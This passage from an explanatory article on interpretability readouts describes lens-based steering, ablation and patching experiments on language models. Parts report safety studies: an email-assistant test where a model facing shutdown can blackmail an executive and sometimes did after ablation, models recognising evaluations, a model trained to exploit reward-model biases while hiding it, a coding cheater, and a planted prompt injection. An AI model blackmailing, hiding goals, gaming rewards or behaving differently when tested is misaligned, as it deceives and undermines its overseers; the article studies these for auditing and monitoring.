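The discussion under the post showed that part of Qwen's error was a constant offset. Suppose two activations have the values 10 and 12 in some coordinate, and their reconstructions have 15 and 17. Each reconstruction is off by 5, while using the mean, 11, for both would be off by only 1. But the reconstructions preserve the difference between the two activations, and subtracting 5 from each makes them exact.

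Before a correction for the average offset, only 10 of the 39 reconstructions for easy problems that Qwen solved beat the mean. After the correction, more than three-quarters of the reconstructions for the 123 easiest problems did. The NLA therefore distinguished between problems better than its raw score suggested. However, it still missed the price of the soup, which a description of the arithmetic would need.

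### Sentences compared with a token list

Sentences can show how ideas are related. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. A token list could contain "Russian" without showing whether it referred to the user, the coming reply or the vodka mentioned in the message. The descriptions led Anthropic's researchers to suspect faulty training data and to find prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

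A sentence can also name an idea that has no token of its own. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) takes a middle way between token lists and sentences by building a direction for each candidate phrase and scoring it against the activation. Each phrase gets its own score, as in a token list, but the phrases don't form statements.

Errors are harder to spot in full sentences than in a token list. An invented quotation can fit smoothly into a paragraph, while a false match such as "Garland" looks out of place in a list. Anyone can also trace the fixed calculation that produces a token list, but we can't tell which part of an activation led a verbaliser to a particular claim.

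NLAs also take much more compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 graphics processors, or 576 processor-hours, compared with about 11 to fit a Jacobian lens for a Qwen model a third of the size. Reading one activation then requires generating around 500 tokens, whereas the lens needs one extra matrix multiplication. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A lightly fine-tuned model may not need its own NLA, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an NLA trained on the original model still works on such versions with little loss in FVE.

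## Testing whether the model uses what the readout names

A word in a readout can be correct and still play no part in the task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example with short passages whose language is obvious but never named. After a Spanish passage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages. "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens's readout about equally often in all four tasks.

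Anthropic's researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. The model now gave French as the language and Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as the author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence in the middle of it. Over eight passages, the answers about the language followed the swap on nearly every trial, while results on the other two tasks hardly changed. The model used "Spanish" to answer the questions, but not to continue the passage or detect the French sentence.

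The researchers made this swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model could still draw on the Spanish text when continuing it. In a related experiment, they made the swap at every position. The model read a passage with lines of about 46 characters, and the researchers replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties. When asked, the model gave the line length as 65 instead of 46 and the first letter of the count as "S" instead of "F". But the swap made no difference when the model only had to continue the passage and break the lines at the right width. No numbers appeared in the readout during that task either, so the model seems to keep track of line length in a form the lens doesn't show.

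### Adding, removing and swapping a word

These experiments change an activation along a token's J-lens vector. Steering adds a multiple of the vector v to the activation, which gives h + αv. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along v, which gives h − (v · h)v if v has length 1. A swap exchanges the amounts of two words:

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of the matrix V are the two J-lens vectors. The two numbers in c are the activation's coordinates on these vectors, meaning the amounts of each that add up to the closest approximation of the activation h. They equal V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. The function σ swaps the two numbers.

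For example, suppose the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (4.6, 0.8). This activation equals 4 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8), so c = (4, 1) and σ(c) = (1, 4). The difference is (−3, 3), so the formula subtracts three "Soccer" vectors and adds three "Rugby" vectors:

(4.6, 0.8) − 3 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.4, 3.2)

The swap lowers the dot product with "Soccer" from 4.6 to 3.4 and raises the one with "Rugby" from 3.4 to 4.6. A real activation has thousands of coordinates, and the swap doesn't change any part of it that is at right angles to both vectors.

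Ablating "Soccer" in this example would leave (0, 0.8). The dot product with "Rugby" would then drop from 3.4 to 0.64, because the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors overlap. An ablation can weaken related words as well as its target, which makes it harder to tell which word mattered.

Researchers can do the same with vectors from other lenses. On questions that require several facts, ablating the J-lens vector for the intermediate step changed the model's output about twice as much (measured by KL divergence) as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. Earlier researchers had already found intermediate steps with the logit lens and redirected the model's answers by patching along the directions it gave them, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, probably goes too far in describing the logit and tuned lenses as mainly decoding tools with little use for interventions.

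### From reporting a word to reasoning with it

In the simplest test, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the readout just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every position, the model answered "Rugby".

This is weak evidence about reasoning. The Jacobian lens defines its vectors by their average effect on the output, so adding the "Rugby" vector should make the model more likely to say "Rugby". A better test swaps a word that isn't the answer, as in the earlier example, where replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6.

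The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step questions, replacing the intermediate step in each with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps also affected planning. In the couplet about the soldier, the model had ended its second line with "the coming fight". After the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme influenced a word that came before it.

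In another test, the prompt showed the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A. It described the last outcome as having made the model either happy or sad, and asked the model to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice and then answer with a single letter. At the end of the prompt, the readout contained words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these words reversed the choice in both cases. Neither word was a possible answer, so the swap must have worked through the model's later processing.

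### Which part of a concept has the effect

Other directions might represent the same concept and work just as well. To check, the researchers made concept vectors without the lens. For the naming task, they used the "Tell me about" vectors described earlier, which have the average for other concepts subtracted. They used gradient pursuit to split each concept vector into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

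For two-step questions, the vector for each intermediate step was the average activation over prompts that implied that step through different clues, minus the average over all the intermediate steps. A combination of 25 J-lens vectors explained about 10–15% of the variance of these vectors. The table shows how often swaps succeeded along the part explained by the J-lens vectors and along the remainder.

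| What the researchers swapped | Naming task: target in top five (%) | Two-step questions: implied answer first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 88 | 60 |
| Combination of J-lens vectors | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0 | 6 |

For the last row, the researchers held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values so that later layers couldn't write the new concept back into them. This removed most of the remainder's effect, which suggests that the remainder had worked largely by changing those coordinates. Even so, the remainder had a 28% success rate without this restriction, so a direction with no clear word attached can still change an answer.

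In the naming experiment, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6.5% of a vector's squared length has about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling enlarged the J-lens part nearly four times as much as the remainder. The result shows that the J-lens directions have more effect at equal strength, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural size.

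The small share of variance isn't surprising in itself. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance in the activations. Variance measures how much the activations differ along a direction, which doesn't determine how strongly that direction affects later layers. A direction can have a large effect even if the activations hardly vary along it.

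### Could the swap have inserted the answer?

Replacing the intermediate concept in a two-step question can change the answer even if the model never used that concept as a step. For example, the prompt might be "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" overlap, replacing "France" with "China" also replaces some of "Paris" with "Beijing", which could change the answer directly.

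In an invited commentary on the paper, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, considers whether the model could reach "Paris" without identifying the country first. In one version, "Paris" is roughly the sum of a general French direction and a direction for capital cities. The model could work out separately that the clue is about France and that the answer should be a capital, then add the two directions.

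Anthropic's researchers tested whether swapping an intermediate word, such as "France", changes the model's output only because the word resembles the answer, "Paris". If so, swapping "France" should work no better than swapping "Paris" directly. They swapped either the intermediate word or the answer over different ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. In the layers between the points where the two swaps took effect, swapping the intermediate word changed the output more than swapping the answer did.

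Nanda finds this persuasive, although his team's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B included some prompts where the two swaps worked about equally well. The argument also assumes that the lens finds good vectors for both words at the same depth. If its vector for "Paris" were inaccurate in early layers, swapping the answer there would look ineffective even if the model were already using the answer.

Arithmetic gives stronger evidence, because the same number can lead to different answers depending on where it enters the calculation. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the readout from Sonnet 4.5 contained 21, 42 and 49, the results of the three steps. It also contained "doubled", which seems to combine the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation. The researchers swapped these and other words in the upper half of the model.

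| Swap | Implied calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 42 to 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 became the top prediction |
| 21 to 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 became the top prediction |
| "doubled" to "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 became the top prediction |
| 4 or 17 to another number | A different first sum | Almost no effect |
| 7 to another number | A different last sum | Implied answer more likely, but 49 still first |

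Adding the vector for 63 produced 70 in one place and 133 in the other. A vector that only contained part of an answer couldn't explain both results, so the later layers must have applied the remaining steps to the number they received. Intervening on the vectors for 4 and 17 had no effect, which suggests that the model does the first addition in a form these J-lens vectors don't capture.

The order in which the numbers appear across layers fits this account. In Opus 4.5, the readout ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through the model, 42 around 79%, and 49 only in the last few layers. To check the order without the lens, the researchers averaged activations over many prompts where, for example, the first sum was some number other than 21. They subtracted the average for prompts where it was 21 and added the difference to the activation at a single layer.

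Changing 21 in this way altered the answer at around 71% depth, but not earlier or later, presumably because the model had already computed 42 by 79%. Changing 42 worked at around 79%, and changing 49 worked only near the end. These depth ranges may overlap more than they appear to, because the paper reports only 25 evenly spaced layers, so 71% and 79% are just two measurements apart.

### When an intervention changes nothing

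In one experiment, researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the model's activations on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. They then tried 16 such prompt templates covering countries, months, animals and number words. The answer implied by the swap ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. A failed swap has several possible explanations.

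Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 attempts and accounted for more than half of the 76 successes, while number-word swaps failed in all 48 attempts at normal strength. Failures were more common when the original word's direction had been weak before the swap. The model may handle small numbers without any such direction, or it may use one that differs from the number's J-lens vector, and a failed swap can't show which.

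An intervention can also fail because it covers too few layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) repeated the experiments on two models that run the same layers several times. Ouro runs all 48 of its layers four times and rebuilds its intermediate content on each pass, so a swap or ablation has to cover all the remaining passes. In Huginn, which repeated a block of four layers 16 times in this study, interventions worked only within a window of about two repetitions.

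The result also depends on how many directions are removed. Wang and Reid found a case where removing one direction had no effect but removing ten did. Different kinds of intervention can also give different results. In Huginn, Wang and Reid could redirect the model's own computed content into different words 98% of the time. But when they injected new content and asked the model to report it, it did so in none of 97 trials.

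Even a well-placed ablation can make a word look unused if the task doesn't need it. Anthropic's researchers used 63 prompts that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and "the famous iron tower". They asked Sonnet 4.5 to name either the country described or a different one. Removing "France" at 38–54% depth hardly affected the first task, but made the model wrongly answer "France" about five times as often in the second. Removing another country instead produced a much smaller increase.

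Removing the "France" vector at 75–92% depth made the model less likely to say the word in both tasks. The early vector seems to help the model avoid the word, while the late one helps produce it. An experimenter who tested only the early layers and the first task would have concluded that the model wasn't using "France" there.

### When removing a word stops the model from writing it

Interventions are harder to interpret when the model writes a long answer. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Without an intervention, the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

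The researchers removed the J-lens vectors for the 28 tokens they had chosen as signs that the model recognised a test. The share of runs in which the model mentioned a test dropped to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). They concluded that recognising the test was one reason the model had behaved well, but not the only one, since it still refused in most runs.

Nanda points out that the ablation may only have made the model less likely to write words such as "fake" and "scenario". A model that writes "this is clearly a test" reads that sentence as it continues, and is probably less likely to choose blackmail. Blocking the sentence could therefore change the decision even if the J-lens vectors had no other role in it.

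The ablation probably did more than stop the model from mentioning a test. The model didn't mention one in about 52 of the original runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of them. At a rate of 7%, we would expect about four attempts. However, the runs where the model naturally left out the mention may differ in other ways. A more direct control would prevent the model from writing the 28 tokens without changing its activations, and then measure how often it attempted blackmail.

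A broader ablation experiment partly guarded against this problem. At each position, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors but spared those for tokens among the model's ten most likely outputs. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgments barely changed, so the ablation hadn't just disabled the model.

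The same contrast appeared within one set of maths word problems, where the ablation harmed performance much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This makes sense if the J-lens vectors normally carry intermediate results, since the model can read those results from its own text once it has written them down.

Adding a word's vector to the activations doesn't always make the model say the word immediately. In one experiment, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. They added the vector for "lightning" while the model was reading the user's message. The model named lightning only at the point in its answer where it had to identify the thought. A general push towards saying "lightning" doesn't easily explain this timing, though the question did invite the model to look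 for an unusual word.

### Patching a model that reasons in vectors

Patching can test a readout without using a word's direction. The experimenter copies an activation from one run into another and only needs to know how the two runs differ. This is useful for models that reason in vectors, because the earlier evidence that their readouts contain correct arithmetic steps was only correlational.

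Researchers tested whether a model uses what the readout names on a version of Llama 3.2 1B that they had trained with CODI, a method that compresses written reasoning into a few vectors. Their model produced six of these vectors before answering. In one problem, a team has 3 members, recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24.

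The logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. Most of the other tokens had very low probabilities and were hard to interpret. Across 1,000 similar problems, the intermediate results had high probabilities even when the model's final answer was wrong, so their presence didn't show that the model used them correctly, or at all.

The researchers then replaced each vector with an average of vectors from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate results. When the results differed, accuracy fell noticeably, but only for the third or fifth vector. These two vectors therefore carried information about the intermediate results that the model needed, and the model could still use it in a problem with a different story and starting numbers.

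Next, they replaced the fifth vector with one for a different second result, to see whether the answer changed as arithmetic predicts. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than after a random replacement, which rules out mere disruption as the explanation. The predicted answer was still not very frequent, perhaps because the prompt still pointed to the original one.

The researchers removed this competing information by averaging the prompt's activations over 50 versions with different numbers. The model could still identify the type of problem, but it almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original reasoning vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Average vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well, while vectors from problems with different results gave no improvement. The intermediate results therefore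 accounted for most of what the reasoning vectors contributed, although the model usually needed the prompt's original activations as well.

The model was small, and its problems came from 20 templates, each with exactly two intermediate results. The same training also taught it to write its reasoning in words, which may have kept its vectors close to the token vectors that the logit lens uses. A model that learned to reason in vectors without written examples might store its intermediate results just as reliably, but in directions the logit lens can't decode.

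## What a token readout cannot show

If a word is missing from a readout, the model may still represent what the word stands for. The concept may lie in a direction the lens can't decode, or it may have no token of its own. The model may also use the information without forming the word for it.

### Properties a model uses without naming them

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 either to give the next word of a short passage or to name a property of the text. The passage was the same in both cases and came after the question. The researchers measured how often the property's name appeared in the Jacobian lens's top ten as the model read the passage.

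One passage called for an adjective as its next word. When asked for that word, the model output "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When asked which part of speech would come next, the model output "adjective", and related words appeared in the readout at three positions in the passage. The passage was identical both times, so the difference must have come from the question.

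Tense gave the same result. "Past" never appeared while the model was continuing a story in the past tense, but it did appear if the model was asked when the events took place. The researchers report similar results for dialect, formality, grammatical number and tone. The predicted words always fitted the text, as "colour" did in a passage with British spelling.

A fitting next word doesn't prove that the model represents tense itself, since the model might copy nearby verb forms. In another experiment, the same researchers got better evidence from a linear probe for tense. They built the probe from the difference between average activations on two sets of sentences, then removed the part that J-lens vectors could explain. A past-tense sentence raised the probe's value by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. Telling the model to imagine that a present-tense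 sentence was in the past raised "past" in the readout but hardly moved the probe. A readout can therefore miss a property that the text has and show one that the model has only been told to imagine.

The researchers therefore warn that safety monitoring could miss a harmful behaviour if training has reinforced it until it is automatic, because the model might carry it out without any related word appearing in the readout.

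### Directions that change the answer but decode to nonsense

A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, made these vectors from activations at the last token of a prompt:

function vector = average h with worked examples − average h without examples

Each average covered 15 prompts. Nadaf added a multiple of the vector to the activation at one layer and checked whether the model now gave the right answer. The 12 tasks included finding antonyms, forming plurals, translating into Spanish and spelling words backwards. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

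Nadaf also applied the logit lens to prompts without examples or an added vector. The lens passed if, at its best layer, the correct token was in the top ten for more than 10% of the words tested. Steering passed if the model answered correctly more than 10% of the time. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, both passed in 58, only steering passed in 10, only the lens passed in 3, and neither passed in 1. The gap was especially large for capitals in the base version of Llama, where adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88% correct answers but the lens found the capital for at most 5.6% of countries.

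Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring. The lens reached its best score, 5.6%, at layer 32, Llama's last layer, where it should match the model's real output. The expected token was therefore rarely among the model's own ten most likely next tokens, so the problem isn't limited to the middle layers. The steering test was also more lenient, since it counted the capital anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens test checked only the next position for the capital's first token.

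Nadaf found stronger evidence by applying the logit lens to the vectors themselves, as if each were an activation. Even vectors that gave correct answers over 90% of the time, for tasks such as plurals and past tenses, decoded to fragments like "deo", "aber" and "oman". This makes sense if the vector represents an operation. The same past-tense vector has to turn "walk" into "walked" and "sing" into "sang", so it need not resemble either answer. The vectors also tended to work best in early layers, long before the lens could find any answers, so the later layers still had to carry out the operation.

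Nadaf trained a simplified tuned lens to test whether the readout missed the answers because of a change of coordinates. This lens left 13 of 14 gaps open (this part of the paper counts 14 gaps instead of 10). But it only rescales each coordinate and adds a constant, so it can't undo a rotation like the one in the earlier toy example. A full tuned lens can also mix coordinates and might have closed more of the gaps.

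A small neural network trained to find the answers succeeded in 5 of the original 10 cases. For the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma, it had the right letter in its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 8% for the logit lens, so the information was present in a form the logit lens could not read. In the other five cases, the network did little or no better than a copy trained on shuffled answers. Without this control, the network would have seemed to succeed at naming an object's colour. It had the right colour in its top ten over 80% of the time, but so did the copy, because there are only a few common colours to choose from.

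An empty logit-lens readout can't rule out a direction that strongly affects the answer. But Nadaf added the vectors at up to five times their original size, so the experiment doesn't show how much the models rely on such directions in normal use.

### Concepts without a token of their own

A search of a token table can return only single tokens. When Sonnet 4.5 had to work out "photosynthesis" as an intermediate step, the Jacobian lens showed at best "phot". In the blackmail test it showed "black", and "prompt injection" appeared as two separate words that the reader had to connect. Names have the same problem, since the closest token to "Tchaikovsky" is "tch".

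The problem can be worse for numbers, because some models split them into single digits. Opus 4.5's readout of the earlier arithmetic problem contained 21, 42 and 49 as whole numbers, but in a model that splits them, a list containing "2" and "4" could stand for 24, 42 or two separate numbers. Adding the digits' vectors doesn't solve this, because a sum ignores their order. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out that adding token vectors gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same direction.

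The vocabulary determines which concepts have a token. The replication team found four Chinese tokens in Qwen 3.6 27B: 什么意思 ("what meaning"), 是什么意思 and 是何含义 (both "what does it mean"), and 这句话 ("this sentence"). They also tend to appear on ambiguous crossword clues, tweets and puns. When the prompt began with "A poem:", words for the genre mostly replaced them.

The team tested whether the tokens matter by subtracting the tokens' J-lens vectors from the activations and sampling 50 responses per prompt. The model then recognised puns, rhymes and other wordplay less often. For example, it normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but after the subtraction it listed the health benefits of eggs. Subtracting the vector of a random token had little or no effect, even at the highest strength that left the model coherent.

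Removing only the part of the activation that lay along the vectors usually changed nothing. According to the team, a J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses, so removing it leaves some of the concept behind. That is plausible, but the effect of a strong push might also depend on moving activations outside their normal range. The random vectors are a good control for general damage, but they don't rule out every side effect.

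A readout with an English vocabulary would probably miss this step because English has no single token for "what does it mean". The readout might contain "what" or "mean", but a reader would probably ignore such common words. The team also ran an automated search for other tokens that describe what Qwen is doing, and found fewer than they had hoped. They attribute this to the one-token limit, although such representations may also be rare.

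A word in the readout can correctly identify part of a calculation but look unused because its own vector doesn't control that part. "Gcd", for greatest common divisor, appeared in the readout for every problem the team tried that asked for a least common multiple. One way to calculate this multiple is to multiply the two numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor. Changing the activation along the J-lens vector for "gcd" had no effect on the calculation. But when the team made separate vectors for the divisor's value and swapped 9 for 3, the model could be led to give the least common multiple of 27 and 90 as 810 instead of 270, which matches the formula with a divisor of 3 (27 × 90 / 3 = 810).

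### Extending the lens to phrases

Anthropic's researchers propose two ways around the one-token limit. The template lens starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers average the model's activations at the ends of these passages and compute:

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average activation for the word, μ is the average over all the words, and Σ is the covariance of the activations. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the influence of directions along which activations vary a lot regardless of the word, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. If activations were Gaussian, the result would approximate a J-lens vector, for much the same reason that an average Jacobian can match a regression.

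The researchers tested both lenses on 126 questions whose intermediate step was one to four tokens long. The Jacobian lens did well on single-token steps but much worse on longer ones, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. The researchers could also use the template lens to change answers. When they replaced "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" as the intermediate step in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the answer changed from Russian to German.

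The template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and it ranks a few irrelevant words highly on many texts. Someone also has to choose the words in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model.

The oracle lens does not need a fixed list. One trained model proposes phrases for an activation, and a second turns each phrase into a vector like those of the template lens. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model when a combination of these vectors comes close to the activation. On the blackmail test, the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" where the Jacobian lens produced only "black".

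The second model stays fixed during this stage, unlike in a natural language autoencoder, so the two models can't develop a private code together. The researchers expect this to reduce invented details. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance, after rescaling to give all directions equal variance. The method requires training two extra models.

Concept Lens, the method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, takes less preparation. It gives the model the original prompt and a token from an existing lens, prompts the model to complete the token into a phrase, and then scores the phrase against the activation. On 2,400 questions and five open models, the intended phrase reached the top ten 36.6% of the time when the tokens came from the Jacobian lens, and 54.5% when they came from the R-lens, another single-token lens. With the template lens, the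 intended phrase reached the top ten 21.7% of the time.

When the researchers added the correct phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten 80.2% to 98.8% of the time. Most failures therefore happened because the method never proposed the phrase. Even though the readout can now show more than single tokens, a missing phrase is still only weak evidence that the idea is absent from the activation.

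### The part of the activation that words leave out

Sparse combinations of J-lens vectors explain at most 10% more of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations than random directions do. To see what else the activations contain, Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split them into features and checked whether each feature's direction matched a few J-lens vectors.

At most about 15% of the features at any layer did, excluding those that simply produce the next word. Many of the others tracked syntax or formatting, such as the variable in a loop that counts down or the first digit of a page range in a citation, and the lens returned unrelated words for them. A model needs this kind of information to write correct text, just as it needed the line-length count that didn't appear in the readout.

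The Jacobian lens also returns mostly noise in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. One possible reason is that the model hasn't yet formed concepts it could put into words. The researchers tested this by replacing a country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This test didn't use the lens, so the model itself does seem to change near the depth where readouts become clear.

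The lens may also make the early layers harder to read. Its vectors for those layers occupy only a small part of the available space, which makes different words hard to tell apart. Even so, unmixed country names began to appear after a few layers of Sonnet 4.5, and Zahedi and colleagues found country names at the top of the list from layer 1 of Gemma 3 4B. Calling the first third of the layers unreadable is therefore a rough description of one family of models, and even there it doesn't apply to every word.

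### Including the effects of later layers

The logit lens can miss a feature's meaning because it ignores how later layers respond to it. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, try to include these responses when reading individual features from a sparse autoencoder. If two layers remain, and J_1 and J_2 are the Jacobians of what each layer adds, a small change along the feature reaches the output multiplied by:

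(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1

The identity matrix I is the direct effect, which is all the logit lens includes. J_1 and J_2 are the two layers' responses to the feature, and J_2 J_1 is the second layer's response to the first layer's response. If each layer added half of what it received, the direct effect would be 1 but the total effect would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The Jacobian lens also includes the indirect effects, but it averages them over many prompts and reads whole activations.

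Each feature has one vector that determines when it becomes active and another that it adds to the activation. Query Lens traces the first vector back to W_E to list input tokens that should activate the feature, as well as tracing the second forward to W_U to list output tokens that the feature should promote.

Lee and colleagues compared the top 25 tokens in each list with the model's behaviour. The input score measures what share of the tokens that most activated a feature in real sentences were also in its list. The output score measures the same share for the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most when the researchers turned the feature up. The table compares the two methods on the same vectors.

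| Model | Input, logit lens (%) | Input, Query Lens (%) | Output, logit lens (%) | Output, Query Lens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.8 | 39.3 | 12.6 | 15.2 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.7 | 21.8 | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.7 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.9 | 21.7 | 8.3 | 9.4 |

Including indirect effects helped a lot on the input side but only a little on the output side. The tuned lens scored slightly below the logit lens on outputs in all four models, perhaps because it was trained on whole activations instead of single features.

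Query Lens's relative advantage grew with the number of layers between the feature and the input or output, as expected if indirect effects accumulate, but its scores fell with that distance. Even with indirect effects included, its lists missed about 85% to 91% of the tokens that a feature promoted most. One likely reason is that a Jacobian describes the effect of a small change, while the output test fixed features at strengths that could be far from their normal values.

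## How often readouts are right when the answer is known

The best-known examples of the Jacobian lens come from transcripts where nobody knows for certain what the model was computing. They show that the lens can return surprising and sensible words, but not how often those words are right. Measuring accuracy requires cases where the answer is known independently of the readout, and few exist so far.

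### What the case studies leave out

In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an auditing agent told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about. The model looked up interpretability research, and the auditor returned fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model ignored these results in its reply and described research progress it had made up. At a position inside the fabricated text, the readout was mostly "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". Anthropic's researchers conclude that the model had recognised a prompt injection (text planted in a source to manipulate a model that reads it) and omitted the results for that reason.

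This explanation is plausible, and few people would have thought of it from the reply alone, but it rests on one transcript. To judge how strongly "fake" and "injection" support it, we would need to know how often they appear when the model reads genuine search results, including bad news about Anthropic. We would also need an intervention to show that the recognition caused the omission, and this case study doesn't include one.

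In the blackmail test, the readout included "leverage" and "scandal" as Sonnet 4.5 read the emails about the affair, and "threatening", "assassination" and "murder" just before it replied. Yet the model never attempted blackmail without an intervention, so treating these words as a warning would have raised a false alarm. "Fake" and "fictional" have better support, because removing the vectors for such words changed the model's behaviour. But we have no independent record of which scenarios the model took for a test, so we can't calculate how often the words were right.

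Another case study compares a model trained with a hidden objective to one trained without it. Earlier researchers had trained the first model to exploit supposed biases in reward models (the programs that score a model's responses during training) and to hide this from users. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models give recipes with chocolate higher scores. Anthropic's researchers looked for "reward" and "bias" among the lens's top 25 tokens at the start of each response. The words appeared with all three kinds of prompt they tried, including unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared on any prompt in the model without the hidden objective, and neither appeared when the researchers used the logit lens on the model that had it.

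The researchers already knew which two words to count, though. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to pick them out of a list that also contained "ai", "chat" and "assistant". The two words also appeared when the model was only multiplying, so an auditor can't use them to tell when it is acting on its objective.

The same paper examines a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were common in the cheating model's readouts and almost absent from those of a clean model. But the words were already common when the model had only been trained on documents describing such cheating and hadn't yet practised it. At that stage, they could reflect the subject of the documents as easily as an intention to deceive.

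### Turning a readout into a score

Researchers usually measure accuracy by reducing a readout to one number per prompt and comparing it with labels. They often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a detector gives scores of 5 and 3 to two prompts where the model suspects a test, and 4 and 1 to two where it doesn't. Of the four positive-negative pairs, only 3 and 4 are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

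Anthropic's researchers built such a score for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They took the lens's average log-probability for "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted its average for 100 unrelated words such as "guitar". They compared this score with labels from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts as showing unspoken awareness of a test. On these 198 positions and 594 others, the score had an AUC of 0.853.

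The AUC measures agreement between two readouts of the same model, which is weaker evidence than accuracy. If the model was discussing a novel and both methods wrongly labeled this as suspicion that it was being tested, the shared error would raise the AUC.

The AUC also doesn't account for how rare positive cases are. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that selected half of the 198 flagged positions would also select about 7% of the others, or roughly 6,500. Fewer than 2% of the selected positions would then be positive by the NLA's labels.

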